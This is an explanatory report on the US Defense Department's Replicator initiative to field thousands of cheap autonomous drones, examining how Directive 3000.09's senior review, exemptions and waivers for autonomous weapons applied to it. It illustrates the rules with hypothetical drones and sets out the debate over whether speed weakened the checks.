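# The Replicator initiative: fielding autonomous drones fast, and what happened to the checks on autonomous weapons

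## What Replicator was and which checks a new weapon must pass

Replicator was a US Department of Defense initiative to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones and other autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense and the department's second-ranking official, announced it on 28 August 2023 and oversaw it until she left office in January 2025. In September 2024 the Pentagon added a second effort, Replicator 2, to defend against small drones. The original effort, the subject here, became known as Replicator 1.

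Some of the systems on Replicator's list were weapons, and the Pentagon has standing rules for approving weapons. One of these rules, Directive 3000.09, sets its policy on autonomy in weapon systems and requires top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons. The department had reissued the directive seven months before Hicks's announcement. The Pentagon therefore had a hard deadline for autonomous systems and a rule that could delay some of them. This makes Replicator a useful concrete test of whether a program built for speed keeps the checks on what it buys, or avoids or weakens them.

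### The announcement and the reasons for it

Hicks spoke at a defense industry conference in Washington. The goal, according to Breaking Defense's *'Replicator' revealed* (2023), was to give troops "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, across several domains, including air, land and sea. The US military already had a few large, expensive platforms, and Hicks wanted ones that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". A year later, in remarks included in Air University's *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says*, she gave the deadline as the end of August 2025.

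Replicator was mainly a response to China. Hicks argued that China's biggest military advantage is mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. Replicator was supposed to counter this with many small machines that an enemy would find hard to plan for and hard to hit. The war in Ukraine had made the idea look practical. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) notes that Ukraine was using cheap expendable systems, by some estimates as many as 10,000 a month, to offset Russia's larger forces.

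The case for cheap drones also rests on what defense analysts call the cost-exchange ratio. As a hypothetical example, if a drone costs $50,000 and the missile that shoots it down costs $1 million, a defender who stops twenty drones spends $20 million to destroy $1 million worth of hardware and has twenty fewer missiles for the next attack. The argument holds only if the drones are dangerous enough to be worth shooting at and the defender has no cheap alternative, such as jamming.

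Hicks also hoped that a large, visible order could help an American drone industry grow. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), a history of the initiative, describes a "valley of death" between a working prototype and production at scale, where promising military technology tends to fail. It also notes that the Chinese company DJI had nearly cornered the commercial market for small drones, which left American forces working around a Chinese supply chain.

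### What "attritable" means

The Pentagon wanted "attritable" machines. The Department of Defense's *DOD Innovation Official Discusses Progress on Replicator* uses the term for uncrewed platforms that are affordable enough for commanders to tolerate more risk in using them. Attritable doesn't quite mean disposable, because a commander may well want the drone back after sending it somewhere too dangerous for a crewed aircraft.

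The term "attritable" is imprecise. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that attritability is relative, since a platform that is easy to lose in one setting may be indispensable in another. People inside the Pentagon were also unsure what the term meant. Hicks and Sherman report that at the first meeting of Replicator's steering group, one military service's leader asked for a definition that wouldn't conflict with the service's other plans.

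"Attritable" describes price and risk, not whether a machine carries a warhead or picks its own targets, and several of the checks depend on those two facts. Hicks's early examples included solar-powered sensor pods at sea and ground vehicles hauling supplies, neither of which is a weapon. The systems that the Pentagon later confirmed included a weapon, the Switchblade 600. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area, then dives into a target, destroying both itself and the target.

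The word "autonomous" covers a similar range, from a boat that steers itself to a missile that chooses what to hit. Part of autonomy's appeal was resilience. TWZ's *Replicator Is DoD's Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reported that Hicks wanted the systems to keep working together when communications were poor or the enemy had cut them off. A drone that can keep working without its operator is more useful in a war with China, where heavy jamming seems likely. It also has more chances to act without a person deciding, which is why a special policy for autonomous weapons exists.

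### A push from the top, using programs that already existed

Hicks gave a second, more detailed speech on 6 September 2023. She said Replicator was "not a new program of record", meaning that it would not be a formal acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget plans. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) also records her promise to create no new bureaucracy, request no new money in fiscal year 2024, and rely on existing legal authorities.

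Replicator consisted mostly of the attention of two very senior officials, Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They chaired a steering group that met every quarter and chose which systems to speed up. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office for buying commercial technology, coordinated the work between meetings. The armed services nominated the systems and ran their own purchases.

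The Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023) describes how the team selected systems. The team asked Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would fight a war with China, what it needed. It then surveyed the systems the services already had under way and scored them against a set of criteria. The unit also planned to invite bids for new systems, beginning with drones not yet under contract, so Replicator started mostly, but not entirely, from existing programs.

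Hicks and Sherman, who was her speechwriter, are friendly witnesses because they are describing their own work. But their account of the structure agrees with what DIU published at the time, and they are candid about the politics. In July 2023 Senate appropriators had warned the Pentagon against starting new programs outside the normal budget cycle and had made clear that they preferred the services to do the buying, so a new central office would have invited a fight. Hicks also feared that someone inside the Pentagon would water the idea down. The services had agreed to a charter for the steering group that left out both the name Replicator and its subject, and the offices of the three service secretaries received the final speech only the evening before she gave it.

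Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years. For fiscal 2024, Congress cancelled money in accounts the Pentagon had identified as underspending and appropriated it again for Replicator, so the promise of no new money more or less held.

Each system stayed with the service buying it, so it stayed under the ordinary rules. Hicks's two speeches did not exempt Replicator weapons from testing, legal review or policy review. But this arrangement spread responsibility for those reviews across several services, which makes it harder for an outsider to find out whether a particular weapon completed them.

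### How a weapon normally reaches a unit

The Pentagon buys weapons through the defense acquisition system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025), the system is based on Title 10 of the US Code and an internal policy, Directive 5000.01.

A weapon begins as a requirement, a formal statement of something the forces need to be able to do. During Replicator, requirements that concerned more than one service went through a Joint Staff process called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. Planning, budgeting and appropriating then normally take about two years, and longer when Congress is late, as it was throughout Replicator's life. A contractor then develops the weapon, testers try it out, a factory produces it and a unit fields it. A weapon counts as fielded only when a trained unit has it ready to use. The Pentagon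 might have contracted for a thousand drones and received five hundred, but fielded only two hundred. Hicks's target was for fielded systems, the hardest of the three counts to reach.

This process is slow. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that major programs take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. That average comes from the costliest programs, such as submarines and missile systems, and a small drone should take far less time. Since 2020 the Pentagon has had six acquisition "pathways", including one for urgent needs and a "middle tier" for prototypes and fielding within five years. But GAO finds that most programs don't fully follow the practices that let leading companies develop products quickly.

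The Belfer Center's September 2025 study *Is Replicator Replicable?* attributes most of the delay in fielding new weapons to the requirements and budget processes, with their layers of documents and approvals. Hicks and Sherman add that identifying a need and selecting a system to meet it can take one to two years on its own, and that many offices can block a system along the way but no single office can approve it on behalf of them all. These steps determine whether the Pentagon wants a weapon and will pay for it. Assurance is the separate job of establishing whether the weapon works as intended and whether troops may lawfully use it. In principle, a program could cut years from the decision to buy a weapon without changing the assurance checks.

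In an earlier crash program, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates rushed mine-resistant trucks to Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon produced, tested and fielded them at the same time. GAO judged the approach a success. But it relied on proven technology, and Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that the trucks were a ready-made product with no emerging technology to integrate.

### The checks along the way

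There are two main kinds of testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the design meets its specifications, such as the range the contract requires. In operational testing, typical users try the weapon in realistic conditions. A drone that flies forty kilometers over a calm test range can pass the first and still fail the second because a tired soldier can't launch it in the rain. The Pentagon's general test policy, issued in 2020, covers five of the six acquisition pathways. The department also wants faster testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that the department considers modernized testing crucial to getting new equipment to troops sooner.

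In a legal review, lawyers check whether a weapon is consistent with the law of war, treaties and US law. In answers to a Swedish research institute, the Department of Defense (2017) said that an authorized attorney must review every intended purchase of a weapon. Lawyers support the purchase but do not lead it. There is no single review procedure. The Judge Advocate General of the Army, that service's top uniformed lawyer, reviews Army weapons, and the Navy and Air Force have counterparts. Army lawyers were already giving opinions on armor-piercing ammunition during the First World War.

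Safety certification covers the danger a weapon poses to its own side, such as a warhead going off in storage or a battery catching fire aboard a ship. Safety obligations continue after approval. According to the Department of Defense's summary of Directive 3000.09, operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must follow the weapons' safety rules as well as the law of war.

The last check, a senior review under Directive 3000.09, applies only to certain autonomous weapons. According to a notice from DoD ManTech, the Defense Department's manufacturing technology program, top Pentagon officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. By the Pentagon's definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on. If an operator has selected the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous.

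### Four ways a fast program can meet a check

A program in a hurry can go through a check, buy things the check doesn't cover, or get a waiver. The check itself may also be rewritten. Four hypothetical drones illustrate these differences, using the senior review as the check.

Thistle is a loitering munition that searches a stretch of sea and attacks any landing ship that matches its stored images. No operator picks the ship, so Thistle is an autonomous weapon system and needs senior review, once before formal development and again before fielding. Officials may set aside other work to finish a review within days, and they may process other paperwork at the same time, but they still examine Thistle and could reject it.

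Clover is a small quadcopter with a camera. It isn't a weapon, so it needs neither the senior review nor the legal review of weapons. If the Army adds a warhead to Clover and has a soldier choose every target, it becomes a semi-autonomous weapon. It then needs a legal review and weapons testing, but ordinarily no senior review. Buying ten thousand Clovers breaks no rule. A program might fill its list with them because troops need them or because it can get them by the deadline, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

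Programs can also fall outside other checks. Officials who oversee operational testing told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the middle-tier pathway to avoid some of that testing.

Bramble is an armed boat that chooses its own targets, so it clearly needs the senior review. A crisis breaks out, a commander wants Bramble within weeks, and the Pentagon grants a waiver, which excuses the weapon from the review because of urgent military need. Unlike in Clover's case, a senior person must take responsibility for skipping the review. But if the waiver is classified, the public sees the same thing it saw with Clover, a system in the field and no sign of a senior review.

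Nettle works the same way as Thistle. Midway through its development, the Pentagon reissues the directive, and weapons of Nettle's type no longer need the second review. Nettle reaches the field in full compliance but with less scrutiny than Thistle had. A rewrite can also tighten or clarify a rule, and the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 did clarify which weapons need the review. Rewrites of the acquisition rules are not rare either. On 20 August 2025, days before Replicator's deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy signed a memo abolishing JCIDS, the joint requirements process. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) quotes a service official who welcomed the speed but wondered whether the department was now moving faster in the right direction.

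## How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

A weapon needs the senior review only if it counts as autonomous and fits none of four exemptions, so disputes about whether a drone needed the review are usually about definitions. Those definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the edition of Directive 3000.09 that Hicks signed. That edition was in force for all of Replicator's two years, though the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has since ordered an update.

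### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means using force against it. An operator must be a person, so one machine can't act as the operator of another.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions. Adding an abort button doesn't make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous, because it can still fire without an operator's permission.

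A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the firing and guide the weapon to them at the end of its flight. Some "fire and forget" missiles, which lock on only after launch, also count as semi-autonomous. Their crews must follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on.

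The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that these categories depend on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on how advanced the technology is. An old weapon can therefore be more autonomous than a new one. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A drone with far better software is still semi-autonomous if a soldier picks every target.

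The directive's glossary defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. A soldier could select the six tanks on a ridge, for example, but not a general class of targets or a model of tank. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary, Paul Scharre (2023) calls this definition the most significant clarification in the new edition. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes that the phrase had caused considerable confusion.

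The directive doesn't apply at all to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

### Human judgment, but no required human in the loop

Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that called the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Its analyst adds that human judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander who understands how a weapon behaves and decides when, where and why to launch it may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody approves the individual shot.

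US policy doesn't require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each target, though many people believe it does. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then commander of Army Futures Command, said he thought the policy required a person in any decision to use lethal force against another human. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites his remark to show that the misconception reached the top of the Army.

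The directive doesn't ban any class of weapon. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters this when the new edition came out, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. The reviewing officials can approve even a weapon that targets people on its own.

The directive does set conditions, and they apply to semi-autonomous weapons too:

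- Every weapon must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, whichever acquisition pathway its program uses.
- A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions. Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon without limits in time and geography.
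- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and switch its functions on and off.

A drone that doesn't need the senior review still has to meet these conditions, but three of the Pentagon's most senior officials don't have to verify that it does.

### The four exemptions

The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to work autonomously.
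2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. They may select only "materiel" targets, which means equipment and not people.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Jamming a radar is an example.

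The exemption for defending crewed bases and ships fits weapons the military has operated for decades. The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defense systems have automatic modes for salvos that arrive faster than a crew can pick targets. These modes carry risks. Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003, according to Breaking Defense.

Scharre notes that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles isn't limited to local defense against urgent attacks, as the exemption for crewed bases and ships is. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending". He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for protection. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval, and in enemy territory almost any weapon could be described as defending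 the machine that carries it. The cannon would still need a legal review, testing and an operator who could stop it. But the directive doesn't define "defending", and a program like Replicator fields many more uncrewed vehicles that the exemption could cover.

A program that claims a weapon is exempt from the review is supposed to document why, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must make sure that acquisition guidance requires this. Scharre describes the change as adding a box to check, since under the directive's old edition a weapon could move through the whole acquisition system without anyone considering whether it needed the review. The directive doesn't require anyone to publish these records or any official outside the service to agree with them.

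### The two approvals

If a weapon fits no exemption, the service developing it sends a request to the under secretary of defense for policy. Three officials must all approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second unanimous approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

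For the largest programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. Horowitz stressed that the directive doesn't cover earlier science and technology work, so a laboratory can build and fly an autonomous prototype without senior approval. Fielding means operational use, as distinct from tests, exercises and experiments. A unit could therefore try out an autonomous weapon in an exercise before the second approval. But a program can't avoid that approval by calling its drones prototypes, because prototypes that troops use operationally count as fielded.

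At the first approval, officials mostly examine a design and a set of plans. They must verify that:

- the design leaves room for human judgment and keeps attacks within the intended time and area;
- the way the weapon chooses targets, together with the way troops would use it, takes account of the risk to people and things that aren't targets;
- the design, including its safety features and cybersecurity, keeps failures few and limits their consequences;
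- the program has a plan to test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review, and any AI is on course to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

For the second approval, the program must have demonstrated that trained people can use the weapon with appropriate judgment and within the law of war. Testers must have assessed its reliability in realistic conditions and shown that programmers can change the software fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The program also needs a way to monitor the weapon after fielding for changes in its surroundings or data that make failures more likely. Lawyers must have finished their full review.

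The directive sets no numerical pass mark for these requirements. It requires programs to "minimize" failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. The acceptable level depends on the consequences. A munition that hits the wrong object once in a hundred attacks might be tolerable against warships in an empty stretch of sea but not on a road full of civilian traffic. The research under secretary's duties include overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which Scharre expected to help determine how safe the weapons must be.

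To be 95 percent confident that a munition's error rate is below even a modest threshold of one in a hundred, testers would need about 300 independent attacks in a row without an error. If each attack destroyed a drone costing a hypothetical $50,000, the tests would cost $15 million. Simulated attacks and reusable test drones would reduce the cost, though simulations are useful only to the extent that they resemble the battlefield. For a cheap drone on a tight schedule, gathering this evidence could easily take longer than getting the three required signatures.

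### Modified weapons, the working group and waivers

A later version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if it differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or in the countermeasures that the Pentagon expects from an enemy. An ordinary weapon that gains an autonomous mode also needs both approvals, unless its use fits an exemption. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, points out that this applies even if troops have been using the original for years. Commanders in the field also need specific approval to modify or use a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

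The people applying the word "substantially" have wide discretion over what it means. A service that updates a drone's targeting software every few weeks has to decide each time whether the new version still counts as the weapon officials approved.

The 2023 edition created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to help with such questions. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists members from the policy, acquisition, research, AI, testing and legal offices and from the Joint Staff. The group supports the officials conducting a review but has no vote. It also advises a service on whether a weapon needs the review and what problems might come up, but only if the service asks, and a service that is confident its weapon is exempt doesn't have to.

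In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense may waive the review at the request of the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers. A waiver covers the two approvals and the list of things that officials must verify. It doesn't cover the general testing requirements or each service's separate duty to have lawyers review its weapons, which appear elsewhere in the directive. So a weapon with a waiver should still go through testing and legal review, although the three senior officials no longer have to confirm that it did. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

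Until Hicks left office, she and Admiral Grady chaired Replicator's steering group. Hicks could also waive the review, and Grady had one of the three votes in it. This doesn't show that Hicks granted any waivers, but a Replicator system could get one without approval from anyone outside the group's leadership.

### One loitering munition, three versions

The directive includes a one-page flowchart with four questions for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior review. The first is whether officials' earlier approvals cover the weapon, or whether troops will use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. The other three are about whether it fits one of the remaining exemptions. If all four answers are no, the weapon goes to senior review; otherwise, it follows the ordinary acquisition rules.

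Sedge is a hypothetical Army loitering munition. In its original version, a soldier watches video from Sedge's camera, picks out a tank and orders the attack. If the enemy then jams the radio link, Sedge keeps homing in on that tank. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous expressly allows a weapon to home in on a target that an operator has selected, so Sedge counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The Army must still document that conclusion, test the weapon and have lawyers review it.

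The answer becomes less certain as time passes between the soldier's choice and the attack. Suppose the soldier spots the tank on another drone's video and launches Sedge from a distance. After one minute, a tank moving at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within about 0.7 kilometers of where it was seen, an area of 1.4 square kilometers. After ten minutes, the radius is 6.7 kilometers and the area is about 140 square kilometers, which is likely to contain other vehicles. At some point Sedge is searching for any tank rather than flying to the one the soldier chose. The directive requires procedures that keep other targets out of the seeker's view as far as possible, but it sets no limit on time, distance or probability.

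Just Security describes a similar problem with groups of targets. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered for cover. The original formation was clearly a specific target group, but it is unclear whether the swarm may now search the area for the individual tanks.

Suppose the Army installs an update. A soldier draws a five-kilometer square on the map, and for the next half hour Sedge attacks any vehicle inside it that matches stored images of a certain model of tank. The soldier has chosen a place and a type of target, but the glossary doesn't count a type as a specific target group, so Sedge is now an autonomous weapon. It is attacking, so neither exemption for defensive weapons applies, and its warhead is lethal. All four answers are no, and the Army needs both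 approvals. The limits on time and area will help at the review, but they don't exempt Sedge from it, and adding an abort button wouldn't either.

A weapon that keeps its original mode alongside the new one still needs the review. It is less clear whether the review is required if the Army installs the update but orders its crews never to switch on the autonomous mode. The exemption covers weapons without any mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously, and the Army could argue that it has no such intention. Anduril's Altius drone raises the same issue. Just Security reports that the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but that the company's chief executive says an operator must make the final decision to attack. If a weapon is semi-autonomous only because of its orders and settings, its category could change without any change to the hardware.

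The directive also doesn't settle when the Army must ask for the first approval for the updated Sedge. The modification clearly needs approval, but a small program enters formal development after a preliminary design review, and a few weeks of programming to update an existing drone may never include one.

Finally, suppose the Army launches thirty Sedges that share targets with each other. If a soldier selects a formation of six tanks and the munitions divide the six among themselves, the group is still semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target group. But suppose one Sedge detects a seventh tank, which nobody selected, and sends the tank's position to another Sedge, which attacks it. Only a person can be an operator, so the first Sedge's message doesn't count as an operator's selection. If the Army intends the munitions to work this way, it is building an autonomous weapon and needs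 the review.

The directive contains no rules specific to swarms, so it is less clear whether approval of a single Sedge would cover thirty. Sharing creates a new way to fail, because one munition that misidentifies a school bus can pass the mistake to the others. The Department of Defense requires testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", which seems to cover this kind of failure, but that requirement applies only to testing. Whether the weapon needs a new senior review depends on whether the sharing software makes it substantially different, and officials could reasonably disagree about that.

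A swarm can also meet the definition of semi-autonomous while giving its operator very little time to judge targets. If thirty Sedges propose targets and the soldier has two seconds to approve each one, a person has still selected every target. Semi-autonomous weapons must also allow appropriate levels of human judgment, and two seconds may not be enough for that. But because the swarm is semi-autonomous, the three senior officials never have to consider whether it is.

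### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The 2023 edition kept the substance of its definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the phrase about human judgment, the two approvals and the possibility of a waiver. The main differences are these:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
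| Supervised defense of crewed bases and platforms | Exempt | Exempt, even if the weapon is somewhere else on a network |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles | Needs senior review | Exempt if the weapon selects only equipment |
| Semi-autonomous weapons that lose communications | On uncrewed platforms, must not select new targets | No equivalent rule |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
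| Modified weapons | No test for when a change needs new approval | New approval for substantial changes |
| Requests for a waiver | Three officials jointly | Any one of four officials |
| What a waiver leaves in place | Expressly, the legal review | No express exception |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" proper functioning | To provide "sufficient confidence" in it |

The new limits on area and the rule for modified weapons tighten the policy, but other changes loosen it. Scharre explains that the exemption for networked defense no longer requires anyone to be near a supervised weapon, where they could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned.

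The rule about lost communications is the most relevant to Replicator, because Hicks wanted systems that would keep working when an enemy jammed them. In 2012 the Pentagon required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on drones so that they would not start choosing their own targets when the link failed. The 2023 definitions have a similar effect, because a drone that starts choosing targets when it loses its link has an autonomous mode and needs the senior review if the Pentagon intends it to work that way. But this depends on the Pentagon's intent, while the old rule was a design requirement that engineers could test on a range.

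The missing exception for legal review probably matters less than it appears to, because the waiver clause doesn't cover the services' own duty to review weapons. The change in who may request a waiver looks more significant because, as Scharre notes, the officials no longer all need to agree.

### The argument over the wording

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, published a critical review of the new edition soon after its release. The group's main complaint is that in ten years the Pentagon had not explained what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides. It also objects to the waiver and to the lack of any outright ban, particularly on weapons that select people as targets.

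Several of its other objections concern small changes of wording. "Sufficient confidence", which appears six times, is weaker than "ensure". Scharre, who is much friendlier to the directive, also calls it a softer requirement. But no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will behave properly against an enemy who is trying to confuse it, so testers couldn't meet the old requirement.

The Pentagon also removed several references to "control", including one to the danger of losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical ability to carry it out. An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was for technical accuracy. The official added that people had kept asking how control differed from judgment, but removing the word doesn't explain what judgment requires.

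Human Rights Watch's objection to the definition of an "unintended engagement", the event that the directive exists to prevent, is weaker. In 2012 the term meant force that damaged people or objects that operators hadn't meant to target. It now means force against such people or objects. Human Rights Watch worries that the new definition leaves out harm that spreads from an intended target, for example when a strike on a truck also wrecks the clinic beside it. The official replied that the Pentagon meant to broaden the definition. Both have a point, because the definition now covers a shot at the wrong vehicle that misses and damages nothing, but may no longer cover some accidental harm near a legitimate target. However, both editions of the directive expressly include unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so the worst cases like the clinic are still covered.

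Defenders of the new edition mostly answer a different complaint, that the old one was unworkable. Kahn, a researcher on military AI, writes that some Pentagon leaders had treated the 2012 directive as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. Scharre told Breaking Defense that it had been unclear whom to approach or how to start a review. Program managers now have a flowchart, a list of criteria and an office to write to, so they can find out in advance what approval requires. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association described the result as a green light for commanders and managers, since they know which criteria they must meet.

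Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, agrees that the directive makes development easier, and she objects to it for that reason. "It's not a policy of self-restraint," she told Breaking Defense. Clearer procedures don't address her objection, which is about which weapons the United States should be willing to build. They also don't meet Human Rights Watch's request that the Pentagon be open about how it applies the review, including which weapons, if any, have gone through it.

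Predictability still helps a program with a two-year deadline, because managers who know what reviewers will want can arrange the tests and legal opinions early and have less reason to look for a way around the review. It helps least with borderline weapons, such as a Sedge with its autonomous mode switched off, because the service makes the first decision about whether its own weapon is autonomous. If it decides the weapon isn't, it doesn't have to ask the working group for a second opinion.

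## The view that Replicator kept the checks and sped up everything around them

Kathleen Hicks and the officials who ran Replicator with her argue that new weapons arrive late largely because their paperwork waits months for officials to act on it. Nobody learns anything about a weapon during that wait, so a program that eliminates it should be able to go much faster without skipping any tests or legal reviews.

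Hicks and Sherman make this case most fully, and Hicks made parts of it in speeches and interviews while Replicator was under way. Their argument is about buying weapons in general, and their history never mentions Directive 3000.09, although the Pentagon presented the directive as part of the same reforms. The Department of Defense's *Structuring Change to Last* (2024), a fact sheet on innovation, lists the directive's 2023 edition among the department's achievements and calls it a sign of "safe and responsible leadership" in AI and autonomy. The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense* reports that Hicks said in September 2023 that a human is always responsible for the use of force, which is not a promise that a person will approve each target.

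### Time lost in queues

Hicks gave an example in August 2024. Normally, a combatant command (the headquarters that would use a system in war), the Joint Staff, and the service that will buy the system each verify in turn that it meets an approved military need. Each office can take weeks before it passes a memo to the next. For Replicator, officials from all three settled the question on a secure call, bringing in their superiors if necessary.

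Suppose the file for Sedge, the hypothetical Army loitering munition, has to pass three offices, and in each one it waits fifteen working days before an analyst spends two days reading it. If the offices review it one after another, the process takes 51 working days, or about ten weeks. If the three analysts read it at the same time and then join a call, the process takes about three days. The analysts still spend a total of six days reading, so the scrutiny is the same, but the process is more than nine weeks shorter.

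This works because no office needs another's answer before it can start. Hicks and Sherman describe other work that overlapped this way. While some staff matched systems to military needs, others estimated how many a factory could build and at what price, and others looked for existing contracts that the Pentagon could use. If the military then decided it didn't want a system, the staff had wasted a little time.

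Replicator's leaders identified needs and chose the first systems in about three months, instead of the usual one to two years. Air University reports Hicks's statement that some competitive contract awards came three to four months after Congress provided the money, about 66 percent less than the typical time. That implies a typical wait of roughly nine to twelve months. Together, faster selection and contracting saved roughly 15 to 29 months on the systems with the fastest contracts. Neither step involves testing a weapon or deciding whether troops may lawfully use it, so these savings are good evidence for Hicks's side.

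Saving 29 months doesn't explain the whole schedule, though. Hicks said in the same speech that fielding most capabilities at scale could easily take five to ten years. Taking 29 months off five years still leaves about two and a half years, and Replicator had two. Presumably much of the remaining time was saved by choosing systems that had already been in development for years, which doesn't require skipping any checks. But other explanations, including thinner testing, are also possible.

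Hicks could also point to an earlier trial, the Competitive Advantage Pathfinders, which the Pentagon set up in April 2022 to clear obstacles for useful programs that were missing their budget or schedule targets. According to the fact sheet, the first six programs gained an average of two to four years. That figure relies on the Pentagon's own estimates of how long the programs would otherwise have taken, so it may be too high. One of the programs fitted an Army vehicle with equipment that the Navy already used to protect ships. This is a good example of what Hicks had in mind, a working product that organizational boundaries had kept from wider use.

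### The steering group and the working group

When Hicks met reporters at the Defense Writers Group (2023) that November, the moderator reminded her of a remark by Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, that everybody in the Pentagon can say no but only the secretary and the deputy secretary can say yes. Her design for Replicator dealt with this problem.

She took an existing committee, run by an under secretary, and raised it to her level as the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, with Admiral Grady as co-chair. Under its charter, the group would work mainly on one military problem at a time, in 18-month sprints. A problem qualified if it mattered to several services, wasn't being solved fast enough, needed a solution within the Pentagon's five-year planning cycle and might benefit from commercial technology.

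Between the quarterly meetings, DIU's director, Doug Beck, chaired a Defense Innovation Working Group, which met about once a month. Smaller teams on particular tasks met daily or weekly, and Hicks received a written update each week. A team facing a delay could therefore quickly reach someone with the authority to overrule the office causing it.

In Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), an event transcript, Aditi Kumar, who was DIU's second-in-command, said that every organization did what it always does when the Pentagon buys and fields a system, only faster and more collaboratively. The services ran the purchases, combatant commanders worked out how to use the systems, and the research and engineering office led testing and experiments. DIU could have tried to do much of this itself, but Kumar thought that wouldn't last or change the department's culture. She acknowledged that there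 was some tension and that not everything went well.

If Kumar is right, no new office with a deadline to meet took over the testing, which is probably the best structural argument for Hicks's view.

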